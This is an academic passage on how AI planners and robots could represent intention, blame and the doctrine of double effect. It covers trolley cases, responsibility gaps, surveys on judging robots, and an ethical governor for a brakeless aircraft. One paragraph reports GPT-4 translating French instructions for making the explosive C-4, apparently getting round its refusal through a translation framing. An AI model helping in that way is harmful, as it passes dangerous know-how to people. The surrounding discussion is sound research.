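The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of their examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to the agent's utility, any rescue subtracts 1, and saving Tom and Jim subtracts another 10.5 because it ruins a pair of new shoes. The agent saves George, which gives a utility of 9, compared with 8.5 for saving Tom and Jim. If the only alternative in the comparison is doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. If the comparison includes the morally better option of saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes clean, which is a discreditable motive.

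The definition is also subject to the closeness problem. In the loop case, if the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the definition implies that the bystander intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, it implies that the bystander intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the bystander cannot even imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him, which at least makes the choice depend on the agent's beliefs rather than the modeller's preference.

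So far the definition identifies only the variables the agent wants to affect. To find the intended value, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the best outcome the agent considers possible. A surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation therefore intended the patient to live.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this second step can go wrong. For example, a program might recommend videos and receive reward for viewing time. It shows addictive videos, and the user watches them. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program even more reward. Falling asleep is the best outcome for the program, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends it, even though the program cannot influence whether it happens. The definition also implies that the program does not intend the ordinary watching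 it causes.

Ward and colleagues fix outcomes only in particular background circumstances. Under their definition, the program intends the user to watch only when its choice of video determines whether he does, not when he would have fallen asleep anyway. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

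They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility, which gives a quick check. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. The diagram has no path from the car's destruction to Bob's utility, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will. This notion of intention suits double effect, which depends on separating intention from foresight. It is narrower than some legal notions, under which someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to murder the passengers.

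### Inferring intention from behaviour

Beliefs and utilities can't be read directly from most learned systems, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition of intention that needs only behaviour. An examiner guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The two definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so.

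They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, changed its route.

The same test gave an unreliable result when applied to the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Although guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the model's behaviour, this does not establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The added sentence also named the explosive, which may have changed what the model took the text to be, or how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness.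 When a test is conducted in words, the examiner can rarely guarantee an outcome without also giving the system new information.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the agent with the best and worst it could have done. The fullest account is in Cano Córdoba's (2025) thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. For each state before the collision, a program calculates three probabilities of reaching a collision: P_max under the policy most likely to cause one, P_min under the policy least likely to, and P under the car's actual policy. Two quantities follow:

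- agency = P_max − P_min
- intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose that at one moment the probabilities are P_max = 0.9, P_min = 0.1 and P = 0.7. The agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. A moment later, a collision is almost inevitable, with P_max = 0.95 and P_min = 0.9, and the car brakes as hard as it can, so P = 0.9. The quotient is 0, but the agency is only 0.05. The method weights each quotient by its agency, which gives an average of 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71, so the late braking has little effect on the result.

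A quotient above an upper threshold is evidence of intention, and one below a lower threshold is evidence against it. If the quotient falls between the two, or the agency is too low, the program generates similar scenarios and also examines the policy in those. Cano Córdoba claims only to find evidence, because an agent acting at random could behave the same way.

The method has a more serious problem for double effect, since it doesn't distinguish an intended harm from a foreseen one. In the ordinary switch case, the man on the side track dies with probability 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if he does not. Pulling it therefore has an intention quotient of 1 for the man's death, which the method treats as the strongest possible evidence that the bystander meant to kill him. An examiner can restrict the policies used for comparison, but if all of them must save the five, pulling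 the lever is the only one left, so the agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined.

Some learned agents have no model of the world and look up an action for each situation. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such an agent can still have intentions, because training rewarded it for certain outcomes and made the actions that led to them more likely. According to them, an examiner can identify those intentions only by considering the agent together with its training environment. This requires more information than Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ask a system to expose, and an outside investigator may struggle to get it.

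### Degrees of blameworthiness

Intention is only one part of culpability. Ashton and Franklin describe the sliding scale of criminal law, which treats intentional harm as worst, followed by knowing, reckless and negligent harm. A careless driver can be to blame for a death he did not intend.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness as a number between 0 and 1. It depends on how much the agent could have lowered the probability of the outcome, and on what that would have cost. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, let

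δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)).

If c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The overall degree is the highest value across all the alternatives. The modeller chooses N, which must be greater than the cost of every action. A larger N makes cost less of an excuse.

In their example, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 probability of dying. The agent does nothing. For the five deaths, δ = 1 − 1 = 0, so he is not to blame. For the sixth, δ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is his degree of blameworthiness if pulling the lever requires no sacrifice from him.

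Now suppose that the lever is hot, and that burning his hand has a cost of 30 units. With N = 100, his blameworthiness falls to 0.8 × 70/100 = 0.56. With N = 1,000 it is about 0.78, and with N = 31 it is about 0.03. The definition allows all three values of N, so the modeller can make the same omission almost blameless or nearly as blameworthy as it would be if pulling the lever had no cost.

The probabilities need not be the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe he is unlikely to hit anyone. A doctor may believe a drug is safe because he has not read the warning about patients with heart conditions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. This lets the formula cover negligence, but somebody has to decide what a reasonable agent would have known.

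The formula does not include intention. Pulling the lever in the switch case and pushing the man off the footbridge both raise the probability of one man's death from 0 to 1. If cost does not reduce blame, the blameworthiness for his death is therefore 1 in both cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate components of moral responsibility.

An agent can also intend a death, cause it and have a blameworthiness of 0. In a case based on one by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a man called Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones did, so δ is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and add that such certainty is unrealistic. But if Black had only a 90% chance of success, Jones's blameworthiness would be 0.1, which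 seems far too low for a deliberate poisoning.

### Blame in a team

When several agents act, each may bear little blame for an outcome that they could easily have prevented together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, his own restraint would hardly have changed the probability of collapse, so his blameworthiness is low. Treated as a single agent, the group has a blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

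Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it could help to count how many things would have had to be different. If eleven people vote unanimously, for example, each is 1/6 responsible for the result, since a single vote becomes decisive only after five others have switched. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, apply this idea to plans that assign tasks to several agents. They turn the plan into a causal model in which an agent performs a task if the task's preconditions hold and the agent is willing. When the plan fails, an agent's degree of responsibility is m/k, where m is the number of the agent's own failures in the cause, and k is the size of the cause plus the number of other variables that have to be held fixed to show that it is a cause. If there are several ways to identify a cause, the agent gets the highest value.

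In their example, a road needs cables under its surface. Contractor 2 must first do a preparatory job, say digging a trench. Contractor 1 then lays the cables, and contractor 2 surfaces the road. Neither contractor does anything. Contractor 2 clearly failed twice, but contractor 1 could not have laid cables without a trench, so we can't tell whether he would have turned up.

| | Contractor 1's responsibility | Contractor 2's responsibility |
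|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 was willing | 0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Contractor 1 was unwilling | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Alechina and colleagues define blame as expected responsibility. If there is a 30% chance that contractor 1 was unwilling, his blame is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, and contractor 2's is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. They suggest that we may want to presume willingness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under that presumption, contractor 1 has no blame.

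This kind of blame ignores what it would have cost each contractor to do the work. It also covers only the plan's failure. If the team had finished the road on time but killed a pedestrian, the plan would not have failed, so the modeller would have to analyse the death as a separate outcome. But a program can compute responsibility in polynomial time if each task's preconditions can come about in only one way.

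### When nobody is responsible

Under a stricter definition, an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the bad outcome whatever anyone else did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, show how this can leave nobody responsible. In their example, two factories, A and B, store a pollutant, and 15 kg of it will kill the fish in a river.

| Stock at A and B | Order of decisions | Who dumps | Who is responsible |
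|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | either | both | A |
| 10 kg and 10 kg | either | both | A and B |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | simultaneous | one or both | nobody |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | A first, then B | only B | B |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | A first, then B | A, or both | nobody |

When both factories have 20 kg, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other might dump. Jiang and Naumov use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which the fish die and nobody is responsible. The gap comes from the strict definition. The degree of responsibility that Alechina and colleagues use would give each factory 1/2 if both dumped at once.

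Making the factories decide in turn narrows the gap, since B then knows what A has done, but does not close it. If A dumps first, neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live. But A could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if they died, because if A had held back, any deaths would have been B's responsibility. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if n agents act once each in a fixed order, and some combination of actions avoids the harm, then at least one agent is always responsible at some order up to n.

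The alternative is to hold groups responsible. Suppose three factories have 20 kg each, and A holds back but B and then C dump. B and C could together have saved the fish, so both are to blame on a group account, and each can point to the other. Only B has second-order responsibility, because B could have left C solely responsible. This avoids circular blame, but C escapes blame only because it acted last, even though it dumped as much as B. Checking that a system has no gap also becomes much harder as the order increases. At order d, the program has to evaluate a formula with 2d + 1 alternating layers of "for every choice" and "there is a choice".

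### Culpability as a label or a fixed penalty

Most planning models cannot represent these distinctions. A modeller might write a single true-or-false predicate, culpable, or subtract a fixed 10 points for every death in the final state. The table applies that penalty to four of the deaths above, with N = 100 and a cost of 30 for pulling the hot lever.

| Death | Intended? | Blameworthiness | Fixed penalty |
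|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus, killed by Louis's bomb | yes | 1 | 10 |
| The man on the side track, when the bystander pulls the lever | no | 1 | 10 |
| The sixth person, when the agent avoids the hot lever | no | 0.56 | 10 |
| Any of the other five in the hot-lever case | no | 0 | 10 |

The penalty is the same for a murder as for a death that nobody could have prevented. A predicate could separate the last row from the others, but it would need a cut-off that grouped the sixth person's death with either Rufus's murder or the five unavoidable deaths.

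Scaling the penalty by blameworthiness would help with the last two rows, but not with the first two, which differ only in intention. Intention also cannot always be an extra multiplier because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, it sometimes determines whether there is a wrong at all. For example, competition law often prohibits conduct that aims to drive rivals out of business, and fraud usually requires an intention to deceive.

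Even the graded number can be the same for cases that a modeller may want to distinguish. With N = 100, an agent that could have reduced the risk of a death by 0.2 at no cost has a blameworthiness of 0.2. So does an agent that could have prevented a certain death, but only at a cost of 80. A planner that multiplied its penalty by this number would treat a costless precaution and a major sacrifice as equally urgent.

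## The complete double-effect test and its verdicts

A means test and a record of the agent's intentions cover two of the four conditions in Mangan's statement of double effect. A program that applies the whole doctrine must also check that the act is acceptable in itself and that the reason for the harm is grave enough. Lindner and colleagues wrote such a test for plans. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote one for a single action and its effects up to a chosen time, the horizon H.

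### Two definitions, clause by clause

| Subject of the condition | Test for plans | Test for single actions |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself | 1. No action in the plan has a negative label. | F1. The action is not forbidden. |
| The good that the agent seeks | 2. At least one goal fact has a positive label. | F3a. The agent intends at least one good effect. |
| Harm as an aim | 3. No goal fact has a negative label. | F3b. The agent intends no bad effect. |
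| Harm as a means | 4. No negatively labelled fact in the final state is a means to a goal fact. | F4. No bad effect is a means to a good effect. |
| Proportion | 5. The labels of the final state add up to more than 0. | F2. The net utility exceeds a positive threshold, γ. |
| Reluctance | none | F5. The agent would rather not have to act. |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state F5 only in words. Testing it would require a program to work out what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances, which they left for future work. The printed formula for F1 contains a stray negation. Read literally, the formula passes an action only if the program cannot prove that the action is permitted. They clearly meant the wording in the table.

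The two means conditions differ in scope. Condition 4 applies only to harms in the final state that serve the goal. F4 applies to harms at any moment up to the horizon that serve any good effect, including effects nobody aimed at. Suppose the man on the side track has a nephew who will inherit his house, and the modeller gives the inheritance a positive value. The inheritance depends on the man's death, so F4 forbids turning the trolley, even though his death does nothing to save the five. The inheritance does not count under Condition 4 because it is not part of the goal, which seems the better result.

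Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also make F3a stricter by requiring F2 to hold after the program removes every good effect the agent doesn't intend, so the intended good must outweigh the harm by itself. Suppose someone turns a trolley to save a friend, and this kills two people but also saves four strangers. If each life counts as 1, the total is 5 − 2 = 3, but the friend alone gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the action fails. The test for plans would permit it, because condition 5 includes all five people saved.

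### The verdicts on the two trolley cases

The table applies the test for plans to the trolley models of Lindner and colleagues, where the goal is for the five men to survive.

| Condition | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action labels | 0: passes | −1: fails |
| 2. A good goal fact | men=alive, +5: passes | men=alive, +5: passes |
| 3. No bad goal fact | passes | passes |
| 4. No harm as a means | passes | fails |
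| 5. Total of the final state | 4: passes | 4: passes |

In both cases, acting scores 4 and doing nothing scores −4, so condition 5 does not distinguish them. Conditions 2 and 3 do not either, because the goals are identical. The verdicts differ only because of the label on pushing and the means test. A program can therefore give two reasons for rejecting the push: pushing is bad in itself, and the man's death is a means. Each reason depends on a modelling choice. If the modeller labelled the push 0 and used separate variables for the man's position and his death, the push would pass all five conditions.

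The test covers only plans that reach the goal, so it has no verdict on doing nothing. If a program applied the conditions to inaction anyway, inaction would fail condition 5 in both cases. Nothing would then be permissible on the footbridge, which is an awkward result because the only options there are to push the man or do nothing.

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) reach the same result in *Embedded ethics* with their own version of double effect. Pushing fails because the act is bad and the one person's death is the means of saving the five, while doing nothing fails because five deaths are out of proportion to one person's survival.

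### Where zero lies on the scale

Condition 5 compares the final state's value with zero, so the verdict depends on what the modeller counts as zero. In the switch case, the modeller gave survival a positive label. The modeller could just as naturally have labelled only the deaths and given survival 0, since staying alive is the normal state. Pulling the lever then scores −1 and fails condition 5. It also fails condition 2, because the goal fact men=alive no longer has a positive label. Pulling is still better than doing nothing, which scores −5.

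The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose a plan saves one person and kills three others as a side effect, with each survivor labelled +1 and each death −1. The plan scores 1 − 3 = −2 and fails. If the model also includes five people who survive whatever happens, the same plan scores 3 and passes, although doing nothing would score 7.

| Case | Agent acts | Agent does nothing | Condition 5 | Difference |
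|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, survivors labelled +1 each | 4 | −4 | passes | 8 |
| Switch, survivors labelled 0 | −1 | −5 | fails | 4 |
| Save one, kill three | −2 | 2 | fails | −4 |
| Save one, kill three, five people uninvolved | 3 | 7 | passes | −4 |

If the modeller adds the same number to the labels of all the values of one variable, the total of every state rises by that number. The difference between any two states' totals stays the same, but how a total compares with zero can change. A modeller could make any plan satisfy condition 5 by including the fact weather=fine with a label of 100.

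The means test also depends on where the modeller sets zero, because it examines only facts with negative labels. Suppose the modeller assigns 2 if the man on the footbridge lives and 0 if he dies, and 10 if the five men live and 0 if they die. The differences in value between life and death are the same as before, but no fact now has a negative label, so condition 4 has nothing to check. Only the label on pushing still rules out the push.

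The obvious repair for condition 5 is to subtract the score of doing nothing, as in the last column of the table, which gives sensible results in all four rows. But this brings back the problem of choosing a baseline, since doing nothing is not always the right comparison for a nurse or a driver. Condition 2 would need a similar repair, such as requiring that a goal fact be better than what would hold if the agent did nothing.

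Even the repaired condition does not compare a plan with other plans. In the earlier example, the robot takes a short route over a sleeping man to fetch its keys 20 seconds sooner. If keys=held is worth +5, man=injured is worth −3, and every action and other fact is worth 0, the short route scores 2 and doing nothing scores 0. The goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the injury is a side effect. The short route therefore passes all five conditions, although it is a textbook example of a harm without a grave enough reason.

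Lindner and colleagues deliberately made condition 5 weaker than utilitarianism, so a plan need not lead to the best reachable state. A program could also require that no other plan achieves the same good with less harm, as plausible versions of the doctrine do, but it would then have to search through alternative plans instead of checking a single one.

### Counting changes instead of totals

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid part of this problem because F2 looks only at what the action changes. If μ(f, y) is the utility of the fact f at time y, the action must satisfy

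Σ (Σ μ(f, y) for facts the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) for facts it ends) > γ,

where the outer sum runs over every moment y after the action, up to the horizon H. People whom the action does not affect drop out of the calculation, so five uninvolved people cannot rescue a bad plan. The threshold γ also demands a margin, whereas condition 5 accepts any total above zero.

But the printed formula gives the wrong answer in the ordinary switch case. In the simulations, a death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5. Turning the trolley kills P₃, which contributes −1 for each moment that the formula counts. It also saves P₁ and P₂, but this contributes nothing, because their deaths never began and so the action did not end them. The sum is therefore negative, and the action fails. If the program counted only the direct effects of the switch, and not the resulting death, the sum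 would be 0, which is still below the threshold.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord nevertheless report that the switch passes. They ran each scenario once with the action and once without it, and they say these runs help compute F2, so the program probably compares the two. Once all the deaths have occurred, each moment scores −1 with the action and −2 without it, a gain of 1. If F2 is computed this way, it also rejects the plan that saves one and kills three, with or without the five uninvolved people.

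Adding up moments also has strange effects. Suppose turning a trolley would kill one person one moment later than the trolley would otherwise have killed another. Comparing the two runs gives a gain of 1, because somebody is dead for one moment fewer. This exceeds 0.5, so the agent may exchange one life for another.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. That is true of F4, because a longer period contains more harms to check, but a longer horizon can make F2 easier to pass. If the threshold is 0.5, an action with a net gain of 0.1 per moment fails over five moments, because its total gain only equals the threshold, and passes over six.

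### Proportion without a sum

Bonnemains and colleagues do not use numbers. The modeller states directly which harms are proportionate to which goods, and a further rule extends these judgements to sets of effects. They compare two such rules:

- Each bad effect must be proportionate to at least one good effect.
- For each good effect, at least one bad effect must be proportionate to it.

A military drone serves as a test case for the rules. It has orders to destroy a missile launcher before the launcher can hit an ammunition factory. The launcher first fires at a supply shed close to some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, but then the missile harms the civilians.

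If the drone carries on, the only bad effect is the harm to the civilians. The three good effects are that the drone is intact, it has achieved its goal, and the factory is safe. The modellers assume that protecting the factory justifies harming the civilians but that keeping the drone intact does not. Carrying on therefore satisfies the first rule and breaks the second.

Neither rule is satisfactory. Under the first, one good effect can justify any number of bad ones. If the factory's safety justifies harming one group of civilians, it also justifies harming ten groups listed as separate facts. The second rule rejects the plan because it also has a minor benefit, and would accept it if the modeller had listed only the factory's safety.

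Flying into the missile's path fails the test under whichever rule the modeller chooses, because the drone's destruction counts as both a bad effect and the means of protecting the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves object to this verdict, since people would expect a machine to be sacrificed for a human life. A modeller could label the drone's loss as neutral, or argue that the drone's position stops the missile, not its destruction. The second argument would also justify pushing the man off the footbridge.

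### The 2017 simulations

The table gives the size of the models that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used for their switch and push scenarios and the time needed to simulate the events. They put only two people on the main track because any number above one was enough for their purposes.

| Scenario | Formulas | Without the action | With the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 seconds | 1.116 seconds |
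| Push | 38 | 0.602 seconds | 0.801 seconds |

Their theorem prover then took 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b in both scenarios. The whole check, including the two means tests, took just over 4 seconds. The switch passed every condition they had formalised, and the push failed only F4. In the test for plans, the push also fails because of its own label.

In 2017 it was an achievement to have a program check so many parts of the doctrine in a logic that distinguishes what an agent knows, believes and intends. The simulations give little evidence of how the program would perform on larger problems. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement follows from a set of first-order formulas, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expected efficiency problems.

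### Do people judge this way?

One of their reasons for automating double effect was that ordinary people seem to use it. They cite *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), an online survey in which about 5,000 people judged a series of dilemmas in 2003 and 2004. The main analysis used only each person's first answer, to prevent one dilemma from influencing the next.

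In the familiar pair of stories, 89% of respondents said that a passenger may turn a runaway train towards one person to save five, and 11% said that a man may shove someone off a footbridge to stop the train. The gap of 78 percentage points fits the doctrine, but it may also reflect other differences between the stories. Shoving involves physical contact, and it exposes the victim to a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one.

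Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a second pair that differed only in whether the harm was a means. In both stories, someone can throw a switch that sends the train onto a loop leading back to the five. In one, a man on the loop is heavy enough to stop the train. In the other, he is standing in front of a heavy object that will stop it. In the first story, 56% of respondents thought it was permissible to throw the switch, compared with 72% in the second, a gap of 16 points that was smaller than the first pair's.

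The 16-point difference is good evidence that the distinction matters to some people, but weak evidence for a yes-or-no test, because a majority permitted both actions. As in Thomson's loop case, entity removal forbids turning the train onto the heavy man, against the majority view. Effect deletion classifies his death as a side effect in both stories, so its verdicts match the majority view but miss the difference that Hauser and colleagues designed the pair to detect.

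Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated the possible influences more carefully. They had 332 people rate 30 scenarios and two controls on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios included 18 matched pairs, six for each of three distinctions: action versus omission, means versus side effect, and contact versus no contact.

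People rated harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect in all six pairs. The difference ranged from 0.24 points for a story about a chemical to 1.12 for one about a fire. In a version of the footbridge case with a boxcar, using a lever to drop a man onto the track scored 0.50 points lower when dropping him was the means of stopping the boxcar than when it was a side effect. Pushing him by hand scored a further 1.07 points lower. Contact therefore mattered about twice as much as the distinction between means and side effect, and neither formal test has a condition for it. A modeller who labels pushing −1 may be unknowingly encoding the effect of contact.

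People also found the distinction hard to explain. Cushman and colleagues asked them to justify their answers, and accepted a justification if it named a real difference between the two stories that could account for their ratings. 81% of the justifications for the action–omission pairs met this standard, compared with 32% for the means pairs. For the pair about the loop, Hauser and colleagues had to contact respondents again, on average 20 weeks later, because few people gave different answers to the two stories in one sitting. Of the 207 who replied, a third permitted the side effect and forbade the means. Only 23 of them gave a usable justification, and three of those were adequate.

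Cushman and Greene (2011) describe such findings as evidence that people can follow a principle without being aware of it. But Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effect also changes how people represent an event in nonmoral terms, and that these representations help explain the moral judgements. The pattern may therefore come from how people think about causes and intentions in general, rather than from a specifically moral rule.

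The survey by Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern across ages, religions and levels of education. But all the respondents answered in English, and about 84% of those given the familiar pair were from the United States.

A program's agreement with these surveys is therefore modest evidence about the program. Modellers had the switch and the footbridge in mind when they wrote the tests and assigned the labels, so the programs were almost certain to get those two cases right. Running the programs on all six means pairs would be more informative. Even complete agreement would show only that a program predicts what people think, and Thomson herself came to believe that the popular verdict on the switch was wrong.

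### Robots and human agents

These surveys asked about human agents, and people may hold robots to different standards. In two online experiments, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*) gave 316 people a dilemma in which one person would die as a side effect of saving several others. Participants expected robots, more than humans, to make the sacrifice, and blamed robots more for not making it.

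*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three later studies in which people again blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting, when acting would kill one person to save four. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports two experiments with Japanese and American participants that found parallel patterns of greater blame for robots that failed to intervene.

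The difference seems to depend on how the victim dies. In Scheutz and Malle's story, a human or robot repairman deliberately used one person as a means to save four. Participants judged the sacrifice worse than doing nothing, whether the repairman was human or a robot. This fits double effect, although comparing separate studies gives weaker evidence than comparing matched stories.

Other research casts doubt on a general rule that people want robots to save the greatest number:

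- In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), participants in the footbridge experiment gave acting a mean morality rating of 37.5 and not acting 63.8, and these ratings did not reliably differ between human and AI agents. In the switch experiment, however, participants judged AI agents to be more immoral and more blameworthy than humans.
- *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants. They judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.
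- Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, concluded from three studies of a national security dilemma that people apply the same norms to artificial agents and humans but assign different degrees of blame.
- Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, and not on whether it was a human or a machine.

The evidence is too mixed to establish a separate morality for robots, but the blame for inaction exposes a gap in both formal tests. They can determine whether an action is permissible, but not whether it is obligatory. A robot that stands beside the lever and lets five people die violates none of the conditions unless a program treats standing still as an action to test.

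### Can people understand the robot's principle?

People might still accept a robot whose verdicts differ from their own if they could predict what it would do. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) tested this with an online study in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. They recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of the 245 who took between 3 and 30 minutes.

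Each participant read the switch case, a robot's verdict on it, and the robot's reason. The reason reflected one of three principles: avoid actions that are bad in themselves, maximise utility, or do no harm. For example, the do-no-harm robot objected to pulling the lever because this would cause the one man's death. Three of the six groups also read an explanation of the alternative, leaving the lever alone. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts, regardless of their own views.

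People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had read either of the other explanations. Participants could not have relied only on the robot's earlier verdict, because the first two robots both permitted pulling the lever. Explaining the alternative as well seemed to help a little, but the advantage over the shorter explanation was not statistically significant.

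Krarup and colleagues did not include double effect, and suggest that a principle made up of several rules might need to be stated explicitly. The earlier surveys support that suggestion, because most people in them could not name the difference between a death as a means and a death as a side effect, even when it matched their own answers. A participant told only that pulling the lever is permissible because the death is a side effect would have to work out that the same death would be forbidden as a means.

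## Moral rules as constraints, priorities or costs

The tests of Lindner and colleagues check whether a finished plan is permissible. If it isn't, the robot still needs another plan. A planner can generate plans until one passes, as Benninger's did in Sokoban, but it may have to go through many harmful plans first. Designers can instead build the moral rule into the search as a hard constraint that no plan may break, a priority that outranks other aims, or a cost that the planner adds to the time or fuel a plan uses.

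### Ruling plans out

Wyner and colleagues apply their constraint at every step of the search. Their Prolog program uses an action only if the propositions it brings about are acceptable. In one demonstration, the initial state contains the propositions p1 and p2, and p1 is unacceptable. The program finds two acceptable plans. When the modeller adds an action that brings about p1 and p4, the program still finds only those two, because it never uses the new action. The program checks only what an action adds, so the p1 already in the initial state does not make a plan unacceptable. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints similarly allow existing violations.

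Pruning saves work because the program never explores anything that would follow a rejected action. However, it suits only rules that a program can check before the plan is complete, such as a ban on an action or a state. For do-no-harm, the program has to check the complete plan. If a robot dislocates a patient's shoulder and then resets it, the plan violates the principle after one step but satisfies it after two, so pruning at the first step would discard a plan that the principle allows. The means test has a similar problem, because a later action may depend on the harm.

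A designer can also leave the planner unchanged and add a "governor", a separate component that checks the robot's options before it acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a governor in which a "consequence engine" predicts the likely results of each option and a safety and ethics logic then selects among the options.

A governor that can only veto options is no help when every option breaks a rule. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the area to the right. The unmanned aircraft has three possible routes, and the numbers in the table rank the concerns from 1 (least serious) to 4 (most serious).

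| Route | Concerns it may violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Continue straight on | collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

A governor that vetoed every violation would reject all three routes. The unmanned aircraft has no brakes, so it would then roll straight ahead, which is the worst of the three.

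### Choosing the least serious violation

Dennis and colleagues therefore treat ethical concerns as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when it has no better option. Dennis's slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* give a short version of the rule for comparing two plans. The program ignores the concerns that both plans violate, then compares the most serious remaining violation in each. The plan with the more serious violation is worse, and if the two are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

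Turning left and turning right both risk damaging the aircraft, so that concern doesn't distinguish them. Left is better because it involves a collision with hardware rather than people. Turning left violates two concerns and continuing straight on violates only one, but that one is more serious, and no number of lesser violations adds up to a greater one, so the aircraft turns left.

The program listing for this case numbers the concerns in the opposite order from the text, with 4 for damage to the aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. The text defines a lower number as a less serious violation, so with this numbering the aircraft would fly straight on. This is probably a slip, since the paper's listing for another case follows the order in the text, but it shows how easily a ranking can be reversed without looking wrong.

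The rule depends only on whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. A route that would hit one person ties with a route that would hit ten, and a slight risk counts as much as a near certainty.

The aircraft uses its ethical ranking only in an emergency. Normally it follows plans that programmers wrote in advance and checked against the Rules of the Air, which human pilots follow. If none of these plans applies, or the chosen one isn't working, the agent requests new plans from an external planner. The planner returns each plan with a list of the concerns it might violate, and the agent chooses one. In the prototype, the "planner" was a set of routes that the researchers had written by hand for each scenario.

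Whether an action counts as a violation depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air, so the modeller writes a separate list of concerns for each phase of flight. The quality of the planner's choice depends on these annotations. If the planner overlooked the staff member, turning right would appear to risk only damage to the aircraft. The planner would then choose right over left and steer the aircraft towards the person.

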